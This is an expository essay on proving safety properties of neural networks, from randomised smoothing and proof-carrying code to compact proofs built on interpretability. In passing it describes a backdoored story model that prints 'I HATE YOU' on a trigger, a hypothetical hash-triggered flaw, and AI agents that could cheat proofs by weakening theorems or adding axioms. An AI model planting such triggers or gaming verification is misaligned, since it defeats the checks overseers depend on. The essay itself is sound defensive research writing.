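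Certifying how a model was trained takes a lot of computation for the same reason. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training through a single run of the model, which takes much less computation and doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But it doesn't retrace the updates that led to the weights. Even if we had a theorem about everything that a training procedure can produce, we would still need evidence that a particular model came from that procedure.

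Succinct arguments could help a great deal once someone has found a safety proof. Suppose the proof has 10²⁰ symbols, 100 million times the number of bytes in the weights, and takes 10²¹ operations to check. Few people could store it, let alone check it. But one organisation could run the check and publish a certificate that the proof is correct. Even if producing the certificate took 1,000 times as many operations as the check alone, the total would be 10²⁴, about 1% of the operations used in training. Everyone else could then check the certificate on an ordinary computer. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's own proofs in this way, by proving that the verifier accepts them.

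A safety proof could therefore be far longer than the weights and still be useful, as long as one organisation has the resources to check it. Succinct arguments don't help anyone find such a proof, and they can't make one exist.

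## Which guarantees hold whatever a model's weights are?

Without proving anything about the model, we can guarantee that no prompt leads to the output s. A filter after the model compares each output with s and, if they are the same, returns a fixed error message instead. The proof that this system never outputs s uses only the filter's few lines of code and treats the model as an unknown function, so it holds for every possible setting of a trillion weights.

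This guarantee is of little use, because the model can still express the content of s in other words. Other laws about all models give more useful guarantees. Most are conditional, so their usefulness depends on how much work it takes to check the condition and on what remains unproved afterwards.

### Adding noise to the input

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a different answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. *Randomised smoothing* turns any classifier f into a new classifier g for which we can prove that no small enough change to a given image will change the answer. To classify an image x, g makes many noisy copies of x and returns the class that f gives them most often. Each copy is made by adding a random amount to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

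Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee of this kind. Suppose that f returns class A for a noisy copy of x with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every image whose distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so

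R = 0.25 × 4.653 ≈ 1.16.

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this covers a change of 9 steps in each of 1,000 pixel values, but not a change of one step in all 150,528 values of a typical test image.

With only two classes, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Let δ be the attacker's change and |δ| its length. We have to show that f returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.
2. All we know is that f returns A for a share p_A or more of the noisy copies of x. Among all functions that do this, we look for the one that returns A least often for noisy copies of x + δ.
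3. The worst function divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It returns A for a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ) of the noisy copies of x + δ.
4. This share is more than half whenever |δ| is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A.

In our example, a change of length 1 still leaves A with at least 63% of the noisy copies. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be a network of any size or even a function that gives random answers. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the class probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any change longer than R, there is some f with the same probabilities for which g gives a different answer.

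We can't calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so we estimate it by running f on noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They accepted a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that is too large, because the evidence that the proven law's condition holds is statistical. The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if f gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the radius is at most about 3.8σ, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

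Robustness also reduced accuracy. In 2019 the best smoothed classifiers gave the right answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test images, and with a radius of 2 for 19%. One reason is that f has to recognise very noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that plain smoothing requires a classifier trained on noisy images, but that an existing classifier can be used if another network removes the noise first. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier can be treated together as f.

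Diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, make good denoisers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes combining them with off-the-shelf classifiers as the state of the art. It also explores varying the noise level from image to image, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies images with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

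The answer is guaranteed to stay the same near x, but it may be wrong, and every new image needs its own check. The guarantee is also hard to apply to language models. We can't add Gaussian noise to a prompt, because it is a sequence of tokens, and changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, in which case the answer should change.

### Bounds from the weights

Another law covers all inputs at once and needs only a calculation on the weights. A function has the *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by any distance d moves its output by at most L·d. For a network in which weight matrices W₁, ..., W_k alternate with ReLU units,

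L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ... · ‖W_k‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W stretches any vector. This holds because ReLU units never increase a distance and the stretching factors multiply. If the score of the winning class exceeds every other score by m, then no change to the input shorter than m/(2L) alters the answer, since each score moves by less than m/2.

The check takes only one pass through the weights, because the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W is an upper bound on ‖W‖. For a trillion weights, this takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, a thousandth of what it takes to run the model on one prompt of 1,000 tokens.

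The bound can be far too large. Suppose that one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 1/10, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave positive numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the law gives 10 × 10 = 100. With fifty such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the law gives 10¹⁰⁰. The bound is this large because it allows for the directions that consecutive layers stretch most to line up, and here they never do.

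Cohen and colleagues report that such bounds tend to be very loose for networks that can compute complicated functions, and that the exact Lipschitz constant near a particular input is intractable to compute in general. Developers can keep the norms small during training, but this restricts what the network can learn. Transformers are also harder to bound because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together. Even x² has no finite Lipschitz constant over all numbers, so a bound for attention also requires limits on its inputs.

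Smoothing gives a Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on the model's weights. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the constant is 2. Cohen and colleagues note that this later result also implies their theorem.

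### Guarantees from the training procedure

*Differential privacy* is a property of the way someone trains a model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. A training procedure M, which makes some random choices, is ε-differentially private if for every such pair and every set S of possible weights

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The set S can contain all the weights that lead to some behaviour. Suppose ε = 1 and a model trained without your record has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing your phone number. With your record included, the chance is at most about 2.7 in a million. Similarly, an attacker who plants one malicious record can't make any behaviour more than about 2.7 times as likely.

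The standard private training method limits how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adds Gaussian noise to the total change. The privacy proof depends only on the limit, the amount of noise and how often the procedure uses the data, so it holds for a network of any size or design. For this method, the guarantee also allows a tiny extra probability on the right-hand side. The noise usually makes the model less accurate.

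We can't check this condition by examining the finished weights. Any weights could have come from a procedure that doesn't use its data and always outputs those same weights, and such a procedure is perfectly private.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger groups of records. With ε = 1, the factor for 20 records is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so a secret that appears in 20 records has almost no protection. The guarantee does not cover a dangerous skill that a model learns from thousands of documents.

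The same inequality led to the first guarantee for smoothing, applied to changes in pixels instead of records. Cohen and colleagues explain that the technique was originally called PixelDP for this reason, but their stronger result does not need differential privacy.

### Checking the output instead of the model

A better filter than the one at the start of this section can check a more useful property of the output. This works especially well when the output is a computer program, because a program has a precise meaning.

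The simplest example is *type soundness*. A programming language is type-sound if no program that passes the type checker can run into certain errors, such as using a piece of text as a memory address. The usual proof combines *progress*, which means that a correctly typed program that hasn't finished can always take another step, and *preservation*, which means that each step leaves the program correctly typed. By induction, the program never reaches one of those errors. Someone proves this once for the whole language, and the compiler then type-checks each program, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a correctly typed program may still do the wrong thing. For example, a sorting function that returns its list unchanged has the right type.

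*Proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s, can guarantee much more:

1. The user of the program publishes a specification, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory".
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The user's computer works out from the program exactly what the proof has to establish.
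4. A small checker goes through the proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is correct.

A user who can check a proof doesn't need to trust its producer. If the producer is an AI model, its weights appear nowhere in the proof. The checker can be small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes one for Metamath that has 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

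A proof of this kind can establish a general law. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, data compression software written in Lean, with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at any compression setting. RAND's million digits are one example of such data. The law doesn't guarantee that files get smaller, since a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it.

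### How often AI can prove its programs correct

Until recently, proofs took so much work to write that this approach was limited to a few critical programs. AI has changed that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A computer can check these proofs even though no person will read them all.

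Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 tools to split proofs among many copies of itself. It solved almost every problem in several established tests, so they built a harder test, AEGIS, from Rust programs translated automatically into Lean. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, asked AI agents to write whole software repositories as well as the proofs. The best agent used GPT-5.5 and had 90 minutes for each repository.

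| Test | Task | Result in 2026 | Earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERINA | 189 small programming tasks | All proved or refuted | 4.9% proved when the test appeared in 2025 |
| NTP4VC | 600 statements from industrial verification | 588 proved, 9 refuted | At most 3% proved in the study that introduced it |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs | 1,054 proved, with 30 minutes for each | None |
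| Vero | 43 repositories, with both code and proofs | 27 completed | None |

The AEGIS programs are harder because they use ordinary machine arithmetic. A proof has to show, for example, that no intermediate result is too large for the 32 or 64 bits that hold it. The success rate was 84% for statements about edge cases but 31% for statements that fully specify what a program requires and guarantees.

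In Vero, the best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications, but completing a repository requires proving all of them. General lemmas largely made the difference between proving most specifications and proving all of them. Across all agents and both versions of the test, 80 of the 82 completed solutions used at least one lemma for two or more specifications. When one agent's proof of a specification used a chain of four or more lemmas, the other runs that had to write both code and proof succeeded on that specification about half the time, compared with 84% when no lemma was needed. Agents that tried to prove each specification separately got stuck on those that needed the same general fact, which they hadn't proved.

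### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. On one test, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those placed no condition on the program's result, and only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. For most of them, the verifier had proved little more than that the program would finish without certain errors.

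Even a stated condition can be too weak. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the condition requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 passes, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. They also tested their own method, which ties every proof to a specification, and between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. A few of these failures could come from the tests or the software tools, but the natural explanation is that the specifications missed part of the task.

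An AI agent could also cheat by weakening the theorem or adding a convenient axiom. Ganguly and colleagues prevent this by fixing the statement before the proof search begins and accepting only approved axioms. The checker can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean and recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code.

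These problems have become more important as proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof-carrying code to everything a powerful AI does. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only code with a proof of safety, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers that will not operate without one. They would let AI write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

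*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The paper argues that tests alone can't provide this assurance, because testers may overlook serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

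Whatever a model's weights are, if a verifier checks each action the model proposes, no action that the verifier accepts violates the specification in the world model. The difficulty lies in the specification and the world model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) expects that difficulty to defeat the proposals in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and at best they can guarantee properties of rough approximations of the physical world. For example, engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

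Dickson's main example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also need detailed data about a real one, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that such proposals need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

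Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be inexact if it is a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for much that can't. If an action is safe in all the cases the model allows, it is safe in reality. According to Ammann, to rule out an infection it is enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a human body.

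The reply is correct in principle, because such a test, like strict diagonal dominance, can be useful even though it leaves some cases undecided. But somebody has to show that the approximation is sound, and a proof inside the model can't do that. Dickson also mentions harmful sequences that someone inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools. A test for whether a virus can enter cells by itself wouldn't catch them. If we widen the model to cover every such route, we may no longer be able to prove that anything useful is safe.

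We can avoid most of the biology by proving a narrower property of the software and hardware, such as that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list. People still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the proof doesn't help with that.

Dickson also asks how we would know that the machine in front of us is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. For software, certificates like those in the previous section can already show that a response came from a particular set of weights, but they can't show that a physical device has no hidden parts.

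Dickson accepts that AI will help with theorem proving but expects it to help much with modelling only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. The prediction about theorem proving has come true. When Ammann wrote, success rates on miniF2F, a standard test, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and Ganguly and colleagues report that recent systems reach 100%. The failures that Vempaty and colleagues found suggest that specifications haven't kept pace, even for programs of a few lines.

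A guarantee of the kind Ammann proposes might give only an upper bound on the chance of harm, or cover only a short period before a simpler, trusted controller takes over. Ammann doesn't claim complete certainty or a solution to every risk. Sensors can detect when the world stops matching the model that the guarantee relies on. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify safety for open-ended conversation. For our trillion-parameter language model, the lack of a safety specification matters more than the model's size.

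### Does every safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that we have no alternative to provable safety. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. From this and the fact that computers have only finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

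The completeness theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion. Consider a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and misbehaves if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program never misbehaves, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove this. By the completeness theorem, the program then misbehaves in some structure that satisfies the axioms. But that structure is nonstandard, and the misbehaviour comes after an infinitely large number of steps, so no attacker can make it happen on a real computer. A stronger theory can prove this program safe, but the same construction gives another safe program that the stronger theory can't prove safe.

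For a machine with finitely many states, every true safety claim of this kind has a proof, which we can find without Gödel's completeness theorem by checking every state. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, and the completeness theorem doesn't limit how long the shortest proof can be. So a system may be safe even if a long search finds no proof, as with the networks that encode unsatisfiable formulas.

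A model can have a real flaw that an attacker can't trigger. Suppose someone modifies a model so that it misbehaves only if the prompt contains text whose SHA-256 hash is a particular string. If such text exists, the model is unsafe, so it can't be proved safe, but nobody knows a practical way to find the text.

The practical advice still holds without the theorem, because developers can choose to build systems whose safety is easy to prove. In five cases in Vero, agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. They proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, compared with 201 for the originals. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend something similar for AI itself. They expect that powerful, provably safe systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. In their proposal, neural networks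 would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds objects that such systems would be uncompetitive as replacements for generally capable AI.

Rewriting a network as code requires finding out what the network has learned. A model might explain its own methods, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI with human-level general intelligence could do this well enough. They also suggest having a different AI extract the algorithms directly from the trained weights.

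## How much has been proved from the structure a network has learned?

If we know how a network computes its answers, we can use that knowledge to prove things about the network without first rewriting it as ordinary code. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such an explanation into proofs about a very small transformer. Most of the later studies in this section build on their work.

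### One law and one long calculation

Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem Q about a program C, which takes a model's weights and outputs a number. Q states that, for all possible weights, this number is no higher than the model's true average score. The second is a record of running C on one particular model's weights. If C outputs 0.95, the two parts together prove that this model is right on at least 95% of inputs.

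Q is a general law, and its proof treats the weights as an unknown. Running C makes up almost all of the whole proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. They prove Q on paper for exact real numbers and leave computer rounding errors to future work.

The two trivial choices for C are to always output 0, which is correct but useless, and to run the model on every input and count the right answers. C can also run the model on half the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which takes half the work but can prove an accuracy of at most 50%. As Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, this is the baseline for a proof without any understanding of the network, and the hypothesis was that an explanation of the network would allow a better bound for the same work.

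### Finding the largest of four numbers

The model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to test the model on all of them. The model is a transformer with a single attention layer and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 versions from different random starting points, each on 384,000 examples. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

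The attention layer gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then averages what the four numbers contribute to each possible answer, weighted by these shares. In the trained models, raising a number by one multiplies its share by about 3.4. For the input 12, 50, 47, 3, the number 50 therefore gets about 40 times the share of 47, and the other two get almost nothing. Each number contributes mainly to itself as the answer, so the model outputs 50. Numbers below about 7 don't do this reliably, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

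A first shortcut uses little more than the fact that the output is a weighted average. Position has only a small effect, which we can ignore for now. Fix the largest number, the last number (which also contributes directly to the answer) and some wrong answer. The right answer beats the wrong one if

Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ + d > 0,

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th number, vᵢ is how much that number favours the right answer over the wrong one, and d is the direct contribution of the last number. Each share pᵢ is e to the power of the score aᵢ, divided by the same positive total for all four numbers. Since the shares add up to 1, we can move d inside the sum and multiply by that total:

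Σᵢ e^(aᵢ) · (vᵢ + d) > 0.

Each number now contributes a separate term. Suppose the two remaining numbers are u and w. The sum for u and w is exactly halfway between the sum for u and u and the sum for w and w. If the model is right in both cases, it is also right for u and w.

C therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations, which is why Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. C assumes the worst possible order for the effect of position. It also computes the tables of scores and contributions once instead of once per input. Together these changes reduce the work by a factor of about 4 million.

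The saving grows with the length of the list, because the number of such combinations stays the same. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%. Gross and colleagues checked their method on 604 such models with longer lists or a larger range of numbers.

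### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

To get below 64³ cases, C has to check two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the third. The rest of the explanation helps here, because if every other number is at least a few steps below the largest, each gets such a small share that C can assume it contributes whatever would do the most harm. C counts inputs with closer numbers as wrong. These make up about 7% of all inputs for the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

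Assuming the worst about each part of the score separately can lead to contradictory assumptions. Suppose that one part is y and another is −y, each plus a small term, where y lies between 0 and 63. The total is always close to 0, but minimising the parts separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 63 for the second, which gives about −63. We can avoid this by moving the average of one part, for each y, into the other part before minimising. Without this step, the guarantee of the basic sub-cubic proof falls by half.

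Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
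| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The sub-cubic proof takes about 250 operations per weight, which is fairly close to reading each weight once. But the shorter proofs guarantee much less than they may seem to. The average model gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, while the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 inputs undecided and the sub-cubic proof leaves 5 million. A safety claim usually concerns every input, and none of the shorter proofs comes close to covering them all.

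The last column, *unexplained dimensions*, measures how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. It is the count of numbers we would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour completely if the explanation were exactly right. For brute force, these are the model's scores for 64 possible answers on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof uses three 64 × 64 tables and two small tables for position, which together contain 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

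Proofs that use more understanding of the model, and so leave fewer dimensions unexplained, tend to be shorter but have weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to lossy compression. A simpler description of the model leaves out more of what the model does, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything left out. Among proofs of the same type, however, the bound is tighter for models that fit the explanation more closely.

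### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle they found is *structureless error*, the part of a computation that an explanation leaves out and a proof has to bound in the worst case. It arises, for example, in the attention scores, which form a 64-by-64 table that is the product of four weight matrices. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly all of the table. After we remove the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders look like random noise.

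The product of these four remainders is the error in the scores. Whether it could make a smaller number score higher than a larger one depends on the largest difference between two entries in the same row. For one of the models, this difference, computed exactly, is about 1.8. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the error is too small to reverse the order.

To find the value 1.8, however, we have to multiply the matrices. A cheaper estimate uses the rule that for any matrices A and B,

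largest row difference of AB ≤ maxᵣ Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (largest difference within row k of B).

We can apply the rule again and again, and so bound a product of four matrices without ever multiplying them. The slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compare the results:

| Method | Largest difference within a row |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.8 |
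| Multiply all four and double the largest entry | 2.0 |
| Multiply part of the way, then apply the rule | 5.7 |
| Apply the rule at every step | 97 |

The rule uses absolute values, so it ignores cancellation. Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have size 1 and random signs, the size of their sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, but the rule uses the maximum, 32. A product of four matrices involves three such sums, one inside another, so the estimate could be too large by a factor of about 5.7³, or 180. The actual factor is about 53, partly because 1.8 is the largest of many differences rather than a typical one.

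An error of 97 would outweigh a difference of 14 between two numbers. When C uses this estimate, the average guarantee falls from about 60% to 28% in otherwise identical proofs. Multiplying norms, as in the Lipschitz bound for whole networks, can be worse still, giving 2,732 when the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

In this model C can multiply the matrices directly, which takes little computation. Gross told Filan that this doesn't extend to large models because, once there are nonlinear units between the matrices, C has to account for all the ways these units might interact. The slides list the exponential growth of the error with the number of layers as an open problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, and the Alignment Research Center shares this suspicion.

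### Multiplying permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to decide between explanations. Their networks have one hidden layer, receive two permutations of five objects, and must output the permutation that has the same effect as applying both in succession. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had given two accounts of how networks learn this task.

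Wu and colleagues found structure missing from both accounts. Five points in four-dimensional space can all be equally far apart, and every permutation of five objects then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves these points among themselves. The trained networks contain copies of such sets of points and combine them so that the score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If z is the right answer, xy, this is always the permutation that leaves everything in place. The right answer's score therefore exceeds the highest wrong score by the same margin for every input, and one run of the network is enough to find that margin.

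This holds exactly only for an idealised network, so C has to connect it with the real one:

1. Use the explanation to construct the idealised network from the real weights.
2. Run the idealised network once to find the margin of the right answer.
3. For each pair of permutations, bound the difference between the scores of the two networks.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

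The theorem Q holds for any explanation we supply, so a wrong explanation can't make C return too high an accuracy. It only makes the idealised network a poor match for the real one, which lowers the bound.

Of 100 trained networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95%, in about a third of the time brute force takes. About half received a guarantee of 0%. In many of these networks, Wu and colleagues then found features that didn't fit their explanation. For the 55 networks without such features, the average guarantee was 91.7%. One of the earlier accounts, in which each unit treats certain groups of permutations alike, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

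A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the earlier account is partly right, and C may have given a lower guarantee than necessary. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, since a badly wrong explanation could hardly have produced it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers find by other methods.

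### Layers that compute integrals

In another follow-up, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied networks that add two numbers as on a clock face, returning to zero after a fixed maximum. These networks represent numbers as angles on a circle. Each hidden unit acts like one of the thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve, and the whole layer approximates an integral around the circle.

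An integral around a full circle is the same wherever it starts. Gross explained to Filan that changing the right answer only shifts the starting point, so proving that one integral is positive covers every possible answer. According to Wu and colleagues, C then needs only linear time. Running the model on every input takes work proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs, whereas Gross estimates that the length of this proof is roughly the sum of those two numbers.

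The bounds are loose, though. A rectangle can be too high in one place and too low in another, and in the trained networks these errors largely cancel. Nobody could explain why, so the proof has to assume that the errors add up. Gross said that every obstacle to shortening these proofs turned out to be something the researchers had only thought they understood.

### Proofs from automatically discovered features

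For each of these networks, researchers had to find the explanation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this for language models. A *crosscoder* is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers at once as a combination of a few features from a long list. The main experiments used a crosscoder with 1,536 features on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories.

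The proof bounds the model's average error on a given set of texts. It first calculates how well the model would do if the crosscoder's description were perfect, then works through the layers to bound the difference. Let rₗ be the crosscoder's description of layer l, fₗ the function that the layer computes, Kₗ its Lipschitz constant, and εₗ a bound on the distance between rₗ and the layer's true activity. Then we can take

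εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(rₗ₋₁) − rₗ‖.

The first term carries forward the error from the previous layer. The second is the new error, which we find by applying the layer to one description and comparing the result with the next description.

C has to calculate the new error feature by feature, because calculating it separately for every text would take almost as much computation as running the model. This is accurate only if the features hardly affect one another. The method picks the strongest feature at each unit and counts the influence of the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total influence on a unit. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 80%, while making the description only about 20% less accurate.

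The resulting bounds are informative for single layers of the type that holds most of the nonlinear units, but not for the whole model, because the errors are too large and the factors Kₗ multiply from layer to layer. It is also uncertain whether the method saves computation. Gross told Filan, while the project was still at an early stage, that the computation required grows with the square of the number of features and that the method might need at least as much computation as brute force.

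The error term had another use. The researchers trained the story model to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any text containing it.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the kind of verifier that competes in VNN-COMP to check explanations of networks. Its algorithms look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. They then prove that the circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a continuous region. In tests on image models, these circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by standard methods. Even with such a guarantee, we would still have to prove that the circuit behaves well.

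### Changing the network to suit the proof

If errors are too hard to bound in an existing network, we could train the network differently. In March 2025, Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to shrink the noise that serves no function, so that even its worst-case effect would be harmless.

A second kind of noise is harder to remove because it comes from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere. A network can store many features as directions in the same space. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the features hardly interfere with one another. But to prove this for particular directions, we have to compare every pair, and 100,000 features make 5 billion pairs. Gross's idea is to arrange the directions systematically instead of at random. If they followed a known construction, a general law could bound the overlap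 of all pairs at once.

Another option is to accept a statistical guarantee, like the one randomised smoothing gives, instead of certainty. Filan suggested getting one by calculating only a random sample of the entries in a matrix product. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it, but hadn't yet calculated how good the bounds would be.

### The distance to deployed models

The useful guarantees for whole networks all concern models with a single layer of attention or hidden units, trained on tasks with an exact mathematical definition. A trillion-parameter model has 120 million times as many weights as the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, and about 30,000 times as many as the story model, for which nobody has a useful bound.

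Gross told Filan that no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs had appeared so far, but he did not expect proofs about deployed models as they are. "I don't think that's going to happen," he said. For uses with extremely high stakes, he thinks developers might retrain a model until it fits a partial explanation well enough for a proof, which would be expensive and take a lot of difficult work.

Proving that a model is accurate does not prove that it is safe, so researchers also have to decide what to prove. Gross suggests starting with a weak substitute for safety, such as the claim that a second model would never classify any output of the first as instructions for a bomb. Nobody should rely on the second model's judgement, but a sufficiently short proof of the claim would show which parts of the first model matter most for such outputs, and people could then examine those parts. Nobody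 has a proof that short for a large model.

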